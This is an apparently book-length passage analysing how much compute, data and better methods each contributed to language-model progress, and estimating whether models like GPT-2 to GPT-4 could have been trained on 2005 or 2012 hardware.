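
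### Whether low spending was a mistake

A reader commenting under Understanding AI's article defends the people who doubted neural networks, arguing that the conventional wisdom was right because the separate parts of AlexNet did not work until somebody combined them. A funder in 2008 could judge only those parts, so doubt at the time was not necessarily a failure of nerve.

Results at affordable scale gave companies little reason to spend more. The GPU convolutional networks of 2009, the 11-billion-parameter network of 2013 and the large recurrent language model of 2015 all did worse than older methods or smaller networks. A company that had put $100 million into any of these would probably have wasted it. In many other fields, enthusiasts asked for a thousand times more money and were wrong, which is easy to forget in hindsight.

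The objection is much weaker against small experiments designed to show a trend. Hestness and colleagues found their power laws largly with recurrent networks, so measuring them did not require the transformer. The largest LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues used to fit their curve in 2025 took about 10¹⁷ FLOP. One of the gaming cards used to train AlexNet, on sale since 2010, could have done that much computation in a little over two days at a third of its peak speed. Recurrent networks use GPUs inefficiently, so a week or two is more realistic, but plenty of university groups could have run it. A fitted curve would have given Sutskever, Martens and Hinton an estimate of how much they could gain from the brute force they suggested in 2011, though they would still have had to guess what such a model could be used for.

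## How much each cause contributed

Between 2012 and 2023, developers made language models larger, trained them on more text and improved their methods, all at the same time. Ho and colleagues tried to separate these causes statistically. They gathered data on over 400 language models, mostly from about 200 papers. For 231 of them, they found all the data they needed: the number of parameters, the amount of training text, the publication date, and the loss on one of three standard test collections.

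### A scaling law that includes the date

The scaling law L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b assumes that the training method stays the same. Ho and colleagues let the method improve by replacing N and D with effective amounts that grow with the year of publication, Y:

N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year, and the fit has to find the growth rates g and h. If h is 0.5, for example, one training token in 2019 does the work of 1.65 tokens in 2018. Since C = 6ND, effective compute grows at the combined rate g + h, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every

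ln 2/(g + h) years

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula. They tested each one by leaving out a model, fitting the formula to the rest and predicting the omitted model's loss. Their preferred version accounts for about 91% of the variation in these tests. It leaves out E, because they could not determine its value from their data. It gives a halving time of 8.4 months, so a model published two years after another of the same size, and trained on the same amount of data, should perform as if it had used seven times the compute.

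By one estimate, better methods improved performance between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. This figure comes from the ten best versions of the formula behind the estimate, which imply slightly faster progress than the preferred version. Training compute itself grew about a million-fold over the same years. That is about 20 doublings, compared with the equivalent of 14.4 from better methods, so compute supplied about 58% of the total doublings.

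These numbers are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which over nine years means a gain of between 190-fold and 17 million-fold. In the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues give a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, and 22 months would mean only a 30-fold gain. They also warn that no comparison in their data shows a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold.

### Dividing the credit

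Counting doublings works for averages over many models. To explain the difference between two models, Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Suppose a developer can add computing power, a better method or both, with these results.

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Little computing | Perplexity 100 | Perplexity 80 |
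| More computing | Perplexity 50 | Perplexity 40 |

Together the two changes lower perplexity by 60 points. If the developer adds computing first, it contributes 50 points and the new method 10. If the developer adds the new method first, it contributes 20 points and computing 40. The Shapley value of each change is its average contribution over the two orders, so computing gets 45 points, or 75% of the credit, and the new method gets 15 points, or 25%.

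Ho and colleagues considered four factors: more parameters, more data, better use of parameters and better use of data. These can be put in 24 different orders. The last column of the next table gives the sum of the last two factors.

| From | To | More parameters | More data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 12.7% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | Transformer, 2018 | 40.8% | 26.3% | 32.9% |
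| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-2 | 42.9% | 32.5% | 24.6% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 18.9% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 56.8% | 35.9% | 7.2% |

From the 2012 network to GPT-3, scale accounts for 81% of the improvement and better methods for 19%. The share from methods was twice as large up to 2016, before budgets rose sharply. The 19% is lower than the 42% obtained by counting doublings, partly because OpenAI spent far more on GPT-3 than developers spent on a typical model at the time.

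The 19% share for better methods doesn't mean that GPT-3 would have been 81% as good with the methods of 2012. The split relies on the formula's prediction of how a 2012 network would perform with GPT-3's size and data, and nobody had trained one. The "better methods" column also includes the effect of better text, since the formula doesn't separate a cleaner dataset from a network that learns more from the same one. The "more parameters" column combines cheaper chips and bigger budgets, which are separate explanations for the delay.

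### Causes that rose together

Researchers in other fields have separated the effects of hardware and methods by running new programs on old computers and old programs on new ones. Ho and colleagues describe such an experiment with SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Programs from 2019 on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019, so hardware and methods had contributed about equally. The same test for language models would require training a network of 2012 design with GPT-3's computing budget. Without such a test, Ho and colleagues had to rely on models whose developers had improved everything at once, which they acknowledge makes the contributions hard to separate.

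Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out a related problem. Within any year, some laboratories have better methods than others, and the quality of a laboratory's methods affects how much data it chooses to use. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to data and underestimates progress in methods. If they instead use less data to save money, the fit overestimates that progress.

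Whitfill simulated this using the real dataset sizes and dates and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

For a clue to the real direction, Whitfill compares two values of b, the exponent for data. Controlled experiments give about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. In the fit, the rate of progress is the yearly fall in loss divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and says many other things could explain the difference.

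Taken literally, the correction is too large. If it applied to the whole rate, the halving time would be about six years, and the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to threefold, less than most estimates for the transformer alone. Much of the gap between the exponents probably comes from leaving E, the part of the loss that no model can remove, out of the formula. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the corrected scaling law predicts a loss of 2.43 with 30 billion tokens and 2.26 with 300 billion. Ten times the data lowers the loss by only 7% because most of the loss is E. Without E, the formula needs an exponent of 0.03 to fit this small drop, although the true exponent is 0.37. The yearly fall in loss shrinks by the same proportion, so the rate of progress barely changes. Ho and colleagues also found that including E made little difference to the halving time. Whitfill's general objection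 still holds, but we don't know the direction or size of the bias.

### Rebuilding the gain from its parts

Experiments avoid this bias because the researcher chooses the method and the amount of computing separately. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain this way. They began with ablations, experiments that changed one component of a small transformer at a time.

All the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with a transformer, multiply to a predicted total of 21.7-fold, but Gundlach and colleagues measured only 7.9-fold when they made all the changes together. Two improvements can overlap, for instance when both keep gradients at a sensible size, and multiplying their gains then counts the same benefit twice.

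They included estimates from other papers for improvements they had not tested: twofold for mixture of experts, a design that uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token, threefold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. With these included, the total came to 76-fold, which is 290 times too small.

The researchers' explanation is that some improvements save more as training compute grows. They extended their fitted curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they give as the training compute of a notable 2023 model.

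| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of parameters and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found a better balance between parameters and training data. Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into parameters, and GPT-3 had fewer than two training tokens per parameter. With the same compute, OpenAI could have trained a 51-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. The corrected scaling law predicts a loss of 1.99 for that model and 2.01 for GPT-3. A balanced model could have matched GPT-3 with about 40% less compute, and the saving grows with scale. The 3.7-fold figure assumes that developers followed the 2020 advice and then the 2022 advice, which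 outsiders can't check for many models.

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, but most of that is extrapolated, since the table extends the LSTM's curve to about 130,000 times the compute of the largest run. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25% either way and found that the two changes still accounted for most of the gain.

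The 6.5-fold estimate of the remaining gap is the ratio of 22,000 to 3,360, but those two gains cover different periods. The 22,000-fold gain covers the nine years from 2014, while the 3,360-fold gain is counted from 2012. A halving every eight months for eleven years gives 93,000-fold, so over the same period the gap would be about 28-fold.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, better methods mainly benefited those who could pay for large training runs. They estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, about half a day's work for a 2008 gaming card, all the progress in methods up to 2023 reduces the compute needed by only about 20-fold. Someone working at that scale gained more from better chips, which improve 32-fold in ten years under Moore's law.

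The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers with mixture of experts gains 63% a year in efficiency over an LSTM, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale. The same series is always about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so its rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

If the corrected version of MIT FutureTech's figures is right, higher spending accounted for 77% of the growth in compute since 2012, measured in doublings. By that estimate, about 15 of the 20 doublings between 2014 and 2023 came from bigger budgets and about 5 from cheaper hardware.

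| Cause | Doublings | Share, using Ho and colleagues' gain | Share, using Gundlach and colleagues' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigger budgets | 15 | 45% | 49% |
| Cheaper hardware | 5 | 13% | 15% |
| Better methods and data quality | 14 or 12 | 42% | 37% |

The periods don't match exactly, and the methods would have produced far fewer doublings without the budgets. Spending still contributed the most on either estimate. Cheaper hardware contributed the least, but it mattered because chips were already fast enough for AlexNet when these years began.

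### Small models and better data

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* also separates methods that help at any scale from methods that need a lot of compute. Its experiments used two sizes of a model based on GPT-2. A value of 2 in the table means a change halved the compute needed to match the unmodified model, and a value below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
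|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings, a newer way to encode token positions | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention, which moves less data within the chip | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Sparse attention, which compares fewer pairs of tokens | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | 0.67 | 0.93 |

The paper had used earlier publications to estimate gains of about 1.7-fold each for layer normalisation and rotary embeddings, and the smaller model's results are close to those estimates. It classes the first three methods as independent of compute, yet their combined benefit fell by almost half in the larger model. The benefit of sparse and multi-query attention rose, as the paper predicted for methods that need scale. Their values for the larger model look too low, because both reached a lower loss than the unmodified model,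 which by the paper's definition requires a value of at least 1. The experiment covered only two model sizes, and its training runs stopped well short of the best achievable loss, so it shows that gains can change with scale but not how fast.

None of these experiments varied the training text. Patel and Han (2026) did in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on different combinations of the two, similar to the swap researchers made with SAT solvers. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by 3.7, or about 3.6 and 1.9 doublings. A better recipe helped about as much with old text as with new.

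The 12-fold gain is much larger than the threefold gain that Gundlach and colleagues allowed for data. The two figures rest on different measures. Patel and Han could not compare losses between models trained on different text, so they used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Small models may also benefit more from careful selection, since they have little capacity for useless text. Patel and Han expect filtering to help large models less, because these need so much text that strict filtering would mean training on the same pages many times.

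They also think that measuring the changes to models by compute saved understates their value. Much of that work kept large training runs from failing or running out of memory, so its main effect was to let developers use more compute. The same is true of several methods published before 2017. When training fails without a method, the method's value can't be expressed as a ratio of compute.

Data and recipes together reduced the compute needed 44-fold in six years, halving it every 13 months. That rate is slower than Ho and colleagues' estimate, as expected if gains are smaller at small scale.

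### The rates reported in 2026

Newer estimates range from threefold to 60-fold a year, largely because they measure different things. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three with similar halving times: the 8-month estimate from Ho and colleagues, a guess of 6 months by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and 7½ months based on the falling prices of openly available models after allowing for cheaper hardware. Because these are a statistical fit, a guess and a price trend, their agreement is weaker support than three measurements of the same thing would be.

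*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress at 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models of 2023 to 2025. Its author drew a line through the models that reached each level of capability, measured by test scores, with the least training compute so far. The estimate includes improvements made after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Ho and colleagues covered only pretraining.

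Epoch AI's figure from September 2026 concerns the cost of using a finished model. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam. The cost of scoring 75% fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, a 750-fold drop and much faster than the average trend.

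Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the trend. Their performance per dollar has recently grown by about 49% a year, which accounts for roughly a sixth of the halvings in cost. The rest must come from other sources, such as smaller models that do the same work, better software for running them, or lower profit margins. The 13-fold rate doesn't separate these, and it leaves out what developers spent on training.

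*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026), published in November 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how quickly loss, a measure of error in predicting text, has fallen across 13 OpenAI models. The data come from *Perplexity and Intelligence* by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki 2026), which argues that progress in predicting text is the key to understanding progress in AI. The models were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, loss falls more in nine months than it did in the previous four years.

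This rate reflects the combined effect of compute, data and methods at one company, so it can't be used to work out the share of each. It may also reflect timing. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of research at once. If so, the company was catching up, and the rate should fall again. gw doesn't claim to be sure, and the trend covers less than a year, which is too short to test this explanation.

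Loss has become a poorer guide to what a model can do, because developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149, and Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Studies that estimate how much each cause lowered loss therefore miss much of what made recent models useful. This matters less for the years up to GPT-3, which had no reinforcement learning stage.

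### How much computing it took to find the methods

None of these studies covers the years between CUDA and AlexNet. Ho and colleagues' data start in 2012, and their earliest model with a known training compute dates from 2014. Extending their formula back to 2007 would add another 180-fold gain, but their data include no models from those years to check it against.

The amount of compute used in the research itself provides another kind of evidence. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used to pretrain two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated how much compute the experiments in the original paper used and how fast the hardware was. Barnett wanted to find out whether governments could slow progress by limiting access to computing.

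| Innovation | Total compute, FLOP | Hardware speed, trillion FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | Negligible | 50,000 |

About half of the 36 techniques would have been possible under a limit equal to GPT-2's training compute, and about half under a limit of eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no compute because they do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so testing them doesn't require a full training run. But some of these, like ZeRO, needed a lot of hardware for a short time.

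Even these limits are far above the computing power researchers had in 2007, so this is weaker evidence than it first appears that they could have found many of the methods much earlier. Epoch AI estimates GPT-2's training compute at 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. A GTX 280, released a year after CUDA, would need about 290 years to do that much computation at a third of its peak speed. Matching the peak speed of eight H100s would take nearly 13,000 GTX 280s.

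A large company could have afforded the computing for some individual methods. The experiments in the transformer paper would have taken 25 such cards about three months, if the models had fitted in the cards' memory and run as efficiently as they did on later chips. Byte-pair encoding would have taken one card about 17 months.

Barnett's figures show how much computing researchers used, which may have been more than they needed, since they would probably have found ways to test the same ideas with less. But the figures leave out failed experiments, the earlier research behind each paper, and later work that checked whether a method still helped in much larger models. For the transformer, that later work included GPT-3, which took about 8,000 times as much compute as all the experiments in the original paper.

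## Whether a large language model could have been trained in 2005 or 2012

An engineer who already knew the methods behind GPT-2 or GPT-3 could have skipped the research and done only the final training run. Several writers have asked when a machine capable of such a run first existed. They usually divide a model's training compute by the speed of old hardware.

### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang exists when the hardware for a capability is available well before anyone builds it. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term more narrowly, for forecasts about powerful AI. If someone finishes the software when there are already enough computers to run many such systems, many copies could appear soon after the first. If the hardware is still expensive at that point, powerful AI will be rare at first. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* emphasises new algorithms that use existing computers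 far more efficiently.

Others apply the idea to money. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, written after GPT-3's release, argued that technology companies were already investing enough to support models 100 to 1,000 times larger than GPT-3, costing up to about $1 billion each.

With a better program, an ordinary PC could have matched the world chess champion in 1994, three years before IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov using 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips made specially for chess. *Measuring hardware overhang* (hippke, 2020) tested how well a much later program, Stockfish 8, plays on slower computers. It limited the number of positions Stockfish could examine, simulated 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and older programs, and converted the limits into processor speeds. Stockfish reached Kasparov's level at 68 million instructions per second, slightly below the 70 million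 that a 1994 desktop PC could manage.

The largest gap hippke found was a little over ten years, and it shrank on the slowest machines, where no program can do much. These figures are estimates from benchmarks; hippke did not run the matches on old computers.

### Running a model on an old computer

Stockfish only had to run on the old PC, but a language model also has to be trained, which is much harder. Hobbyists have shown how little hardware is needed to run one. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes doing so on a Pentium II computer with 128 megabytes of memory. Yeo (2025) wrote a program that runs one on DOS, the operating system that preceded Windows on PCs. Both started from a short program by Andrej Karpathy, who had also trained several very small models on simple stories.

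| Computer | Parameters | Tokens per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 486 PC, 1990s | 260,000 | 2.08 | Yeo |
| Pentium II PC with Windows 98 | 15 million | 1.03 | EXO Labs |
| ThinkPad laptop, 2004 | 110 million | 1.71 | Yeo |
| Pentium II PC with Windows 98 | 1 billion | 0.0093 (estimate) | EXO Labs |

The 2004 laptop ran a model almost as large as GPT-1 at about one word per second. The billion-parameter model would need nearly two minutes per token on the Pentium, because it does not fit in memory and the program would have to keep reading it from disk. Willison's (2024) note on *Everything I've learned so far about running local LLMs* describes another test, in which Chris Wellons ran a 360-million-parameter model on a laptop from around 2008.

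All these models were trained on modern machines. Producing one token takes about 2N operations and training on D tokens takes 6ND, so training takes as much computing as producing 3D tokens. At 1.71 tokens per second, the 2004 laptop performs about 380 million FLOP/s. Training its 110-million-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 1.45 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the laptop would need

(1.45 × 10¹⁸) / (3.8 × 10⁸) ≈ 3.8 × 10⁹ seconds

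or about 120 years. Training also needs at least four times as much memory, 16 bytes per parameter instead of the 4 bytes of a 32-bit weight.

A minicomputer from the 1970s can train a transformer if it is small enough. The programmer dbrll did this in *ATTN/11*, using a PDP-11 with 32 kilobytes of memory. The network had 1,216 parameters and learned to reverse strings of eight digits. An early Fortran version would have taken about 6.5 hours. dbrll cut the time to 5.5 minutes by tuning the learning rate separately for different parts of the network and rewriting the program in assembly language. So computers could do the transformer's arithmetic decades before 2017. But GPT-2 has more than a million times as many parameters and has to learn from billions of tokens.

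### GPT-2 on the fastest computer of 2005

From 2004 to 2008 the fastest computer in the world was BlueGene/L, which IBM built for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for $290 million. Dynomight asked how long it would have taken to train GPT-2. OpenAI has not published GPT-2's training compute, so Dynomight collected four estimates, which ranged from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and settled on 10²¹. By November 2005 the machine could perform 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which gives

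10²¹ / (2.8 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁶ seconds

or 41 days. At 30% of that speed, a more realistic rate, the run would take about four and a half months.

That is slightly too pessimistic, because 2.8 × 10¹⁴ was the machine's measured speed, not its peak. TOP500's *November 2005* (2005), a ranking of the world's fastest computers, lists it as the result on Linpack, a standard test that solves a large set of equations. The theoretical peak was 3.67 × 10¹⁴, and at 30% of that the run takes about three and a half months. The uncertainty about how much computation GPT-2 required matters more, since Dynomight's four estimates give runs ranging from three weeks to almost nine months. The 30% is also an assumption, because nobody has tried to train a transformer on BlueGene/L's 131,072 slow processor cores.

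These times assume the methods OpenAI used in 2019, and newer ones need much less computing. A note reposted by Willison (2026) reports that a program called nanochat passed GPT-2's average score on 22 tests after 3.04 hours of training on eight H100 GPUs. Even at their full 16-bit speed, those chips could have performed no more than

8 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × (3.04 × 3,600) ≈ 8.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

BlueGene/L could do that much computation in about nine days at 30% of its peak. Engineers in 2005 would also have needed the newer program's training text, or something equally good. Methods that suit an H100 might also work less well on a supercomputer made of ordinary processors.

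The price would have been high but not prohibitive. Spreading the $290 million over seven years of use puts three and a half months at about $12 million. Electricity would have added roughly $200,000 at six cents per kilowatt-hour. OpenAI's run in 2019 would have cost about $43,000 at the rental prices of the time, according to the same note. That is about ten times Epoch AI's estimate of $4,000, which leaves out a cloud company's profit and idle time.

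A large company could have paid $12 million, but it could not have rented BlueGene/L, because the laboratory used it for nuclear weapons research. IBM had a smaller version at its own research centre. This was the second-fastest computer in the world, and it would have needed about 11 months to train GPT-2 with OpenAI's methods, or one month with 2026 methods. Google had already collected far more text by 2005 than GPT-2 needed, although one of Dynomight's readers doubted that there was enough.

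### GPT-4 on gaming cards

*Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) estimates how large a training run a laboratory with unlimited money could have done in 2012 with the GTX 580, the gaming card used to train AlexNet. The simulator estimates how long a large group of GPUs spends calculating and how long it spends exchanging data. In the simulation, the largest three-month run that kept the cards above 80% of their best sustained speed was 10²⁶ FLOP on 16 million cards. The cards would have cost about $5 billion at $300 each.

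The best arrangement uses 1,024 copies of the model. Each copy has its layers in 32 groups, and each layer is split across 512 cards:

1,024 × 32 × 512 = 16,777,216 cards

Today's developers avoid splitting a layer across servers, but slow links waste less computing when the chips are slower too. A GTX 580 can perform about 6,300 operations in the time it takes to send one number to another server, while an H100 can perform about 20,000 in the time it takes to do the same.

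Erdil and Besiroglu say that 2012 technology was enough to train a model as big as GPT-4. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifth of the compute in the simulated run. Scaled down in proportion, GPT-4 would have needed about 3.4 million cards, costing $1 billion. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the GPUs OpenAI actually used cost about $400 million.

The $5 billion covers only the cards. At eight cards per server, the laboratory would also have needed two million servers and a network to connect them. A GTX 580 draws up to 244 watts, so the cards would have drawn up to 3.9 gigawatts, about the output of four nuclear reactors. The order would have exceeded Nvidia's total revenue of $4.1 billion in the year to January 2008.

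Failures would have been an even bigger problem. If each card fails once in five years, one of the 16 million cards fails every ten seconds. Reloading a saved copy of the model takes much longer, so the engineers would have needed software that could keep training while thousands of cards failed each day.

The simulator assumes ideal conditions and does not include such failures. Erdil and Besiroglu mark some of its inputs as speculative, including the delay in sending a message between cards, the delay in starting a matrix multiplication, and the assumption that a card can sustain 85% of its peak speed. They also modelled only two kinds of link for this run, within a server and between servers, so the simulator treats any two of the two million servers as equally well connected. The result shows that the cards' speed and links did not rule out such a run, but it doesn't show that anyone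 could have built the cluster.

### Titan and GPT-3

MIT FutureTech based its price of $12 billion for the same 10²⁶ FLOP on Titan, the leading supercomputer of 2012. Titan cost $97 million, including a later upgrade, and had a peak speed of 27 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. MIT FutureTech assumed that it would run at 25% of peak, which two AI models, Claude Opus and GPT 5.5, had judged reasonable.

The $12 billion and the $5 billion measure different things. MIT FutureTech spread Titan's price over its seven-year life, so the $12 billion pays for about 67 Titans training one model for seven years. Finishing in three months would take about 1,900 Titans, which would cost more than $180 billion to buy.

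Gaming cards look far cheaper in this comparison partly because Titan's price covers a complete machine. Titan's rated speed is also for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need. Its GPUs were about three times faster in 32-bit arithmetic, which is precise enough for training. MIT FutureTech's calculation therefore probably overstates what a training run on Titan would have cost.

A single Titan could have supplied GPT-3's training compute in a reasonable time. At 25% of its rated speed, the run takes

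(3.14 × 10²³) / (0.25 × 27 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 4.7 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 18 months. The machine's cost for that period, including electricity, comes to about $27 million in the dollars of the time. With 32-bit arithmetic the run might have taken as little as six months.

The next table applies the same assumptions to models of three sizes. For the gaming cards, it scales the simulated run down in proportion, so it assumes that the cards reach about half their peak speed. If they reached only a third of peak, as OpenAI assumed for AlexNet, a laboratory would need 50% more cards.

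| Model | BlueGene/L (2005) | Titan (2012) | GTX 580 cards for a three-month run (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.5 months | 41 hours | 160 cards, $48,000 |
| GPT-3 | 90 years | 18 months | 50,000 cards, $15 million |
| GPT-4 | 6,000 years | 99 years | 3.4 million cards, $1 billion |

The owners of one or two supercomputers could have trained GPT-2 in 2005. By 2012, a well-funded university group could have afforded to. With the methods of 2026, about 15 to 20 gaming cards, costing around $5,000, might have been enough. Coates and colleagues trained networks with billions of parameters on 12 and then 64 such cards in 2013, so a cluster of this size was practical.

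GPT-3 was out of reach in 2005, but in 2012 a large company could have bought the 50,000 cards needed to train it. Even if servers and networks had doubled the cost to $30 million, that was less than the $44 million Google paid for the company set up by Hinton and his two students. The cluster would have had about one failure an hour, but training could have resumed from saved copies of the model. For GPT-4, a company would have needed several million cards, with a failure every 46 seconds, and would probably have had to spend well over $1 billion before it had any evidence that the model would be useful.

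Hardly anyone in 2012 had reason to try even the smallest of these runs. In 2011, Sutskever and colleagues had trained their text-generating network for five days on eight GPUs, which was, as far as they knew, the largest use of a recurrent network up to then. The GPT-2 run in the table requires about 360 times as many GPU-days.

### The cost of finding the method

All these reconstructions cover only the cost of one successful run by people who know exactly what to build. Nobody knew this in 2005 or 2012, and researchers needed thousands of experiments to learn it. A laboratory starting in either year would therefore have had to spend most of its money before the final run.

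*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three recent AI companies each spent on computing for research and development with the cost of training the models they released. Training those models accounted for a minority of the spending. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models the companies never released.

| Company | Spending on research computing | Share for final runs | Total as a multiple of final runs |
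|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

At OpenAI's ratio, the $12 million run on BlueGene/L would have become a project of about $125 million that occupied the machine for three years. Even this estimate is probably too low for 2005, because all three companies began with working language models and decades of published research, much of which a laboratory in 2005 would have had to invent itself.

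The transformer paper's experiments took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which BlueGene/L could have done in about four days. If each of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list had taken that much, the total would have been 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, only slightly more than training GPT-2 once. But that total excludes unpublished failures, and the compute used for each new method grew about 2.5-fold a year, so later methods took much more. Researchers also had to wait for one result before choosing the next experiment, and a faster machine shortens only part of that process.

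Dynomight answers this objection with a story about the Romans, who never explored the Atlantic because they saw no reason to. If they had found a chest of gold in Carthage labeled as coming from an island in that ocean, they would still have had to build better ships and find the island, but they would have had a reason to pay for the search. Similarly, a laboratory that knew a large language model was possible could have kept going after disappointing results and ignored research with other aims.

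How much this shortens the search depends on what the laboratory knows. With the complete recipe, it needs almost no search, so the times in the table apply. In Dynomight's thought experiment about a rebuilt civilisation, people know only that 10²¹ FLOP is enough to train a useful model. That figure assumes a design as good as the transformer. The curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an LSTM trained with 10²¹ FLOP would only match a transformer trained with about 180 times less compute. This estimate extends the curves far beyond the data, but people who used an LSTM and relied on the 10²¹ figure could easily have concluded that it was wrong.

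If companies that follow the leaders need fewer experiments, they should spend a larger share of their computing on final training runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in present-day companies and call the evidence inconclusive. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, as predicted, but it could be as low as 12.2% if its video models are left out of the final runs. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Besides knowing that a goal is reachable, followers today can read the leaders' papers and train on text that the leaders' models produce.

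## What forecasters predicted from hardware trends

If computing power determined when large AI models arrived, the trend in computer prices should have been enough to forecast the date. Several people tried to forecast it by estimating how many operations a human brain performs per second and working out when an affordable computer would match that rate. They were predicting machines with human abilities, not language models in particular, so we need to check both whether the hardware arrived on time and whether the abilities came with it.

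### The brain and the $1,000 computer

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer doing the retina's work must perform

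10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He started from an estimate of 10⁹ for the retina and multiplied by 100,000, roughly the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's. He thought machines with human abilities would make economic sense once hardware of that speed cost about $1,000.

In 1990, $1,000 bought a computer that performed a million instructions per second. Reaching 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the same price takes a 100-million-fold improvement, or 26.6 doublings. The year that happens depends on the doubling time, and Moravec had observed three different doubling times.

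| Doubling time | When it applied | Year in which $1,000 buys 10¹⁴ instructions per second |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | After the Second World War | 2043 |
| 18 months | 1980s | 2030 |
| 12 months | Late 1990s | 2017 |

Moravec expected home computers to match the brain before 2030. By one measure, the hardware arrived in time. According to *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a $1,000 gaming card in 2020 could do 125 trillion operations per second on its tensor cores. That speed applies only to 16-bit matrix arithmetic, and the price excludes the rest of the computer. A thousand dollars' worth of A100 did about 16 trillion. If price-performance doubles every 2.46 years, the A100 figure will reach 100 trillion, Moravec's estimate for the brain, in about 2027, which is still before his deadline.

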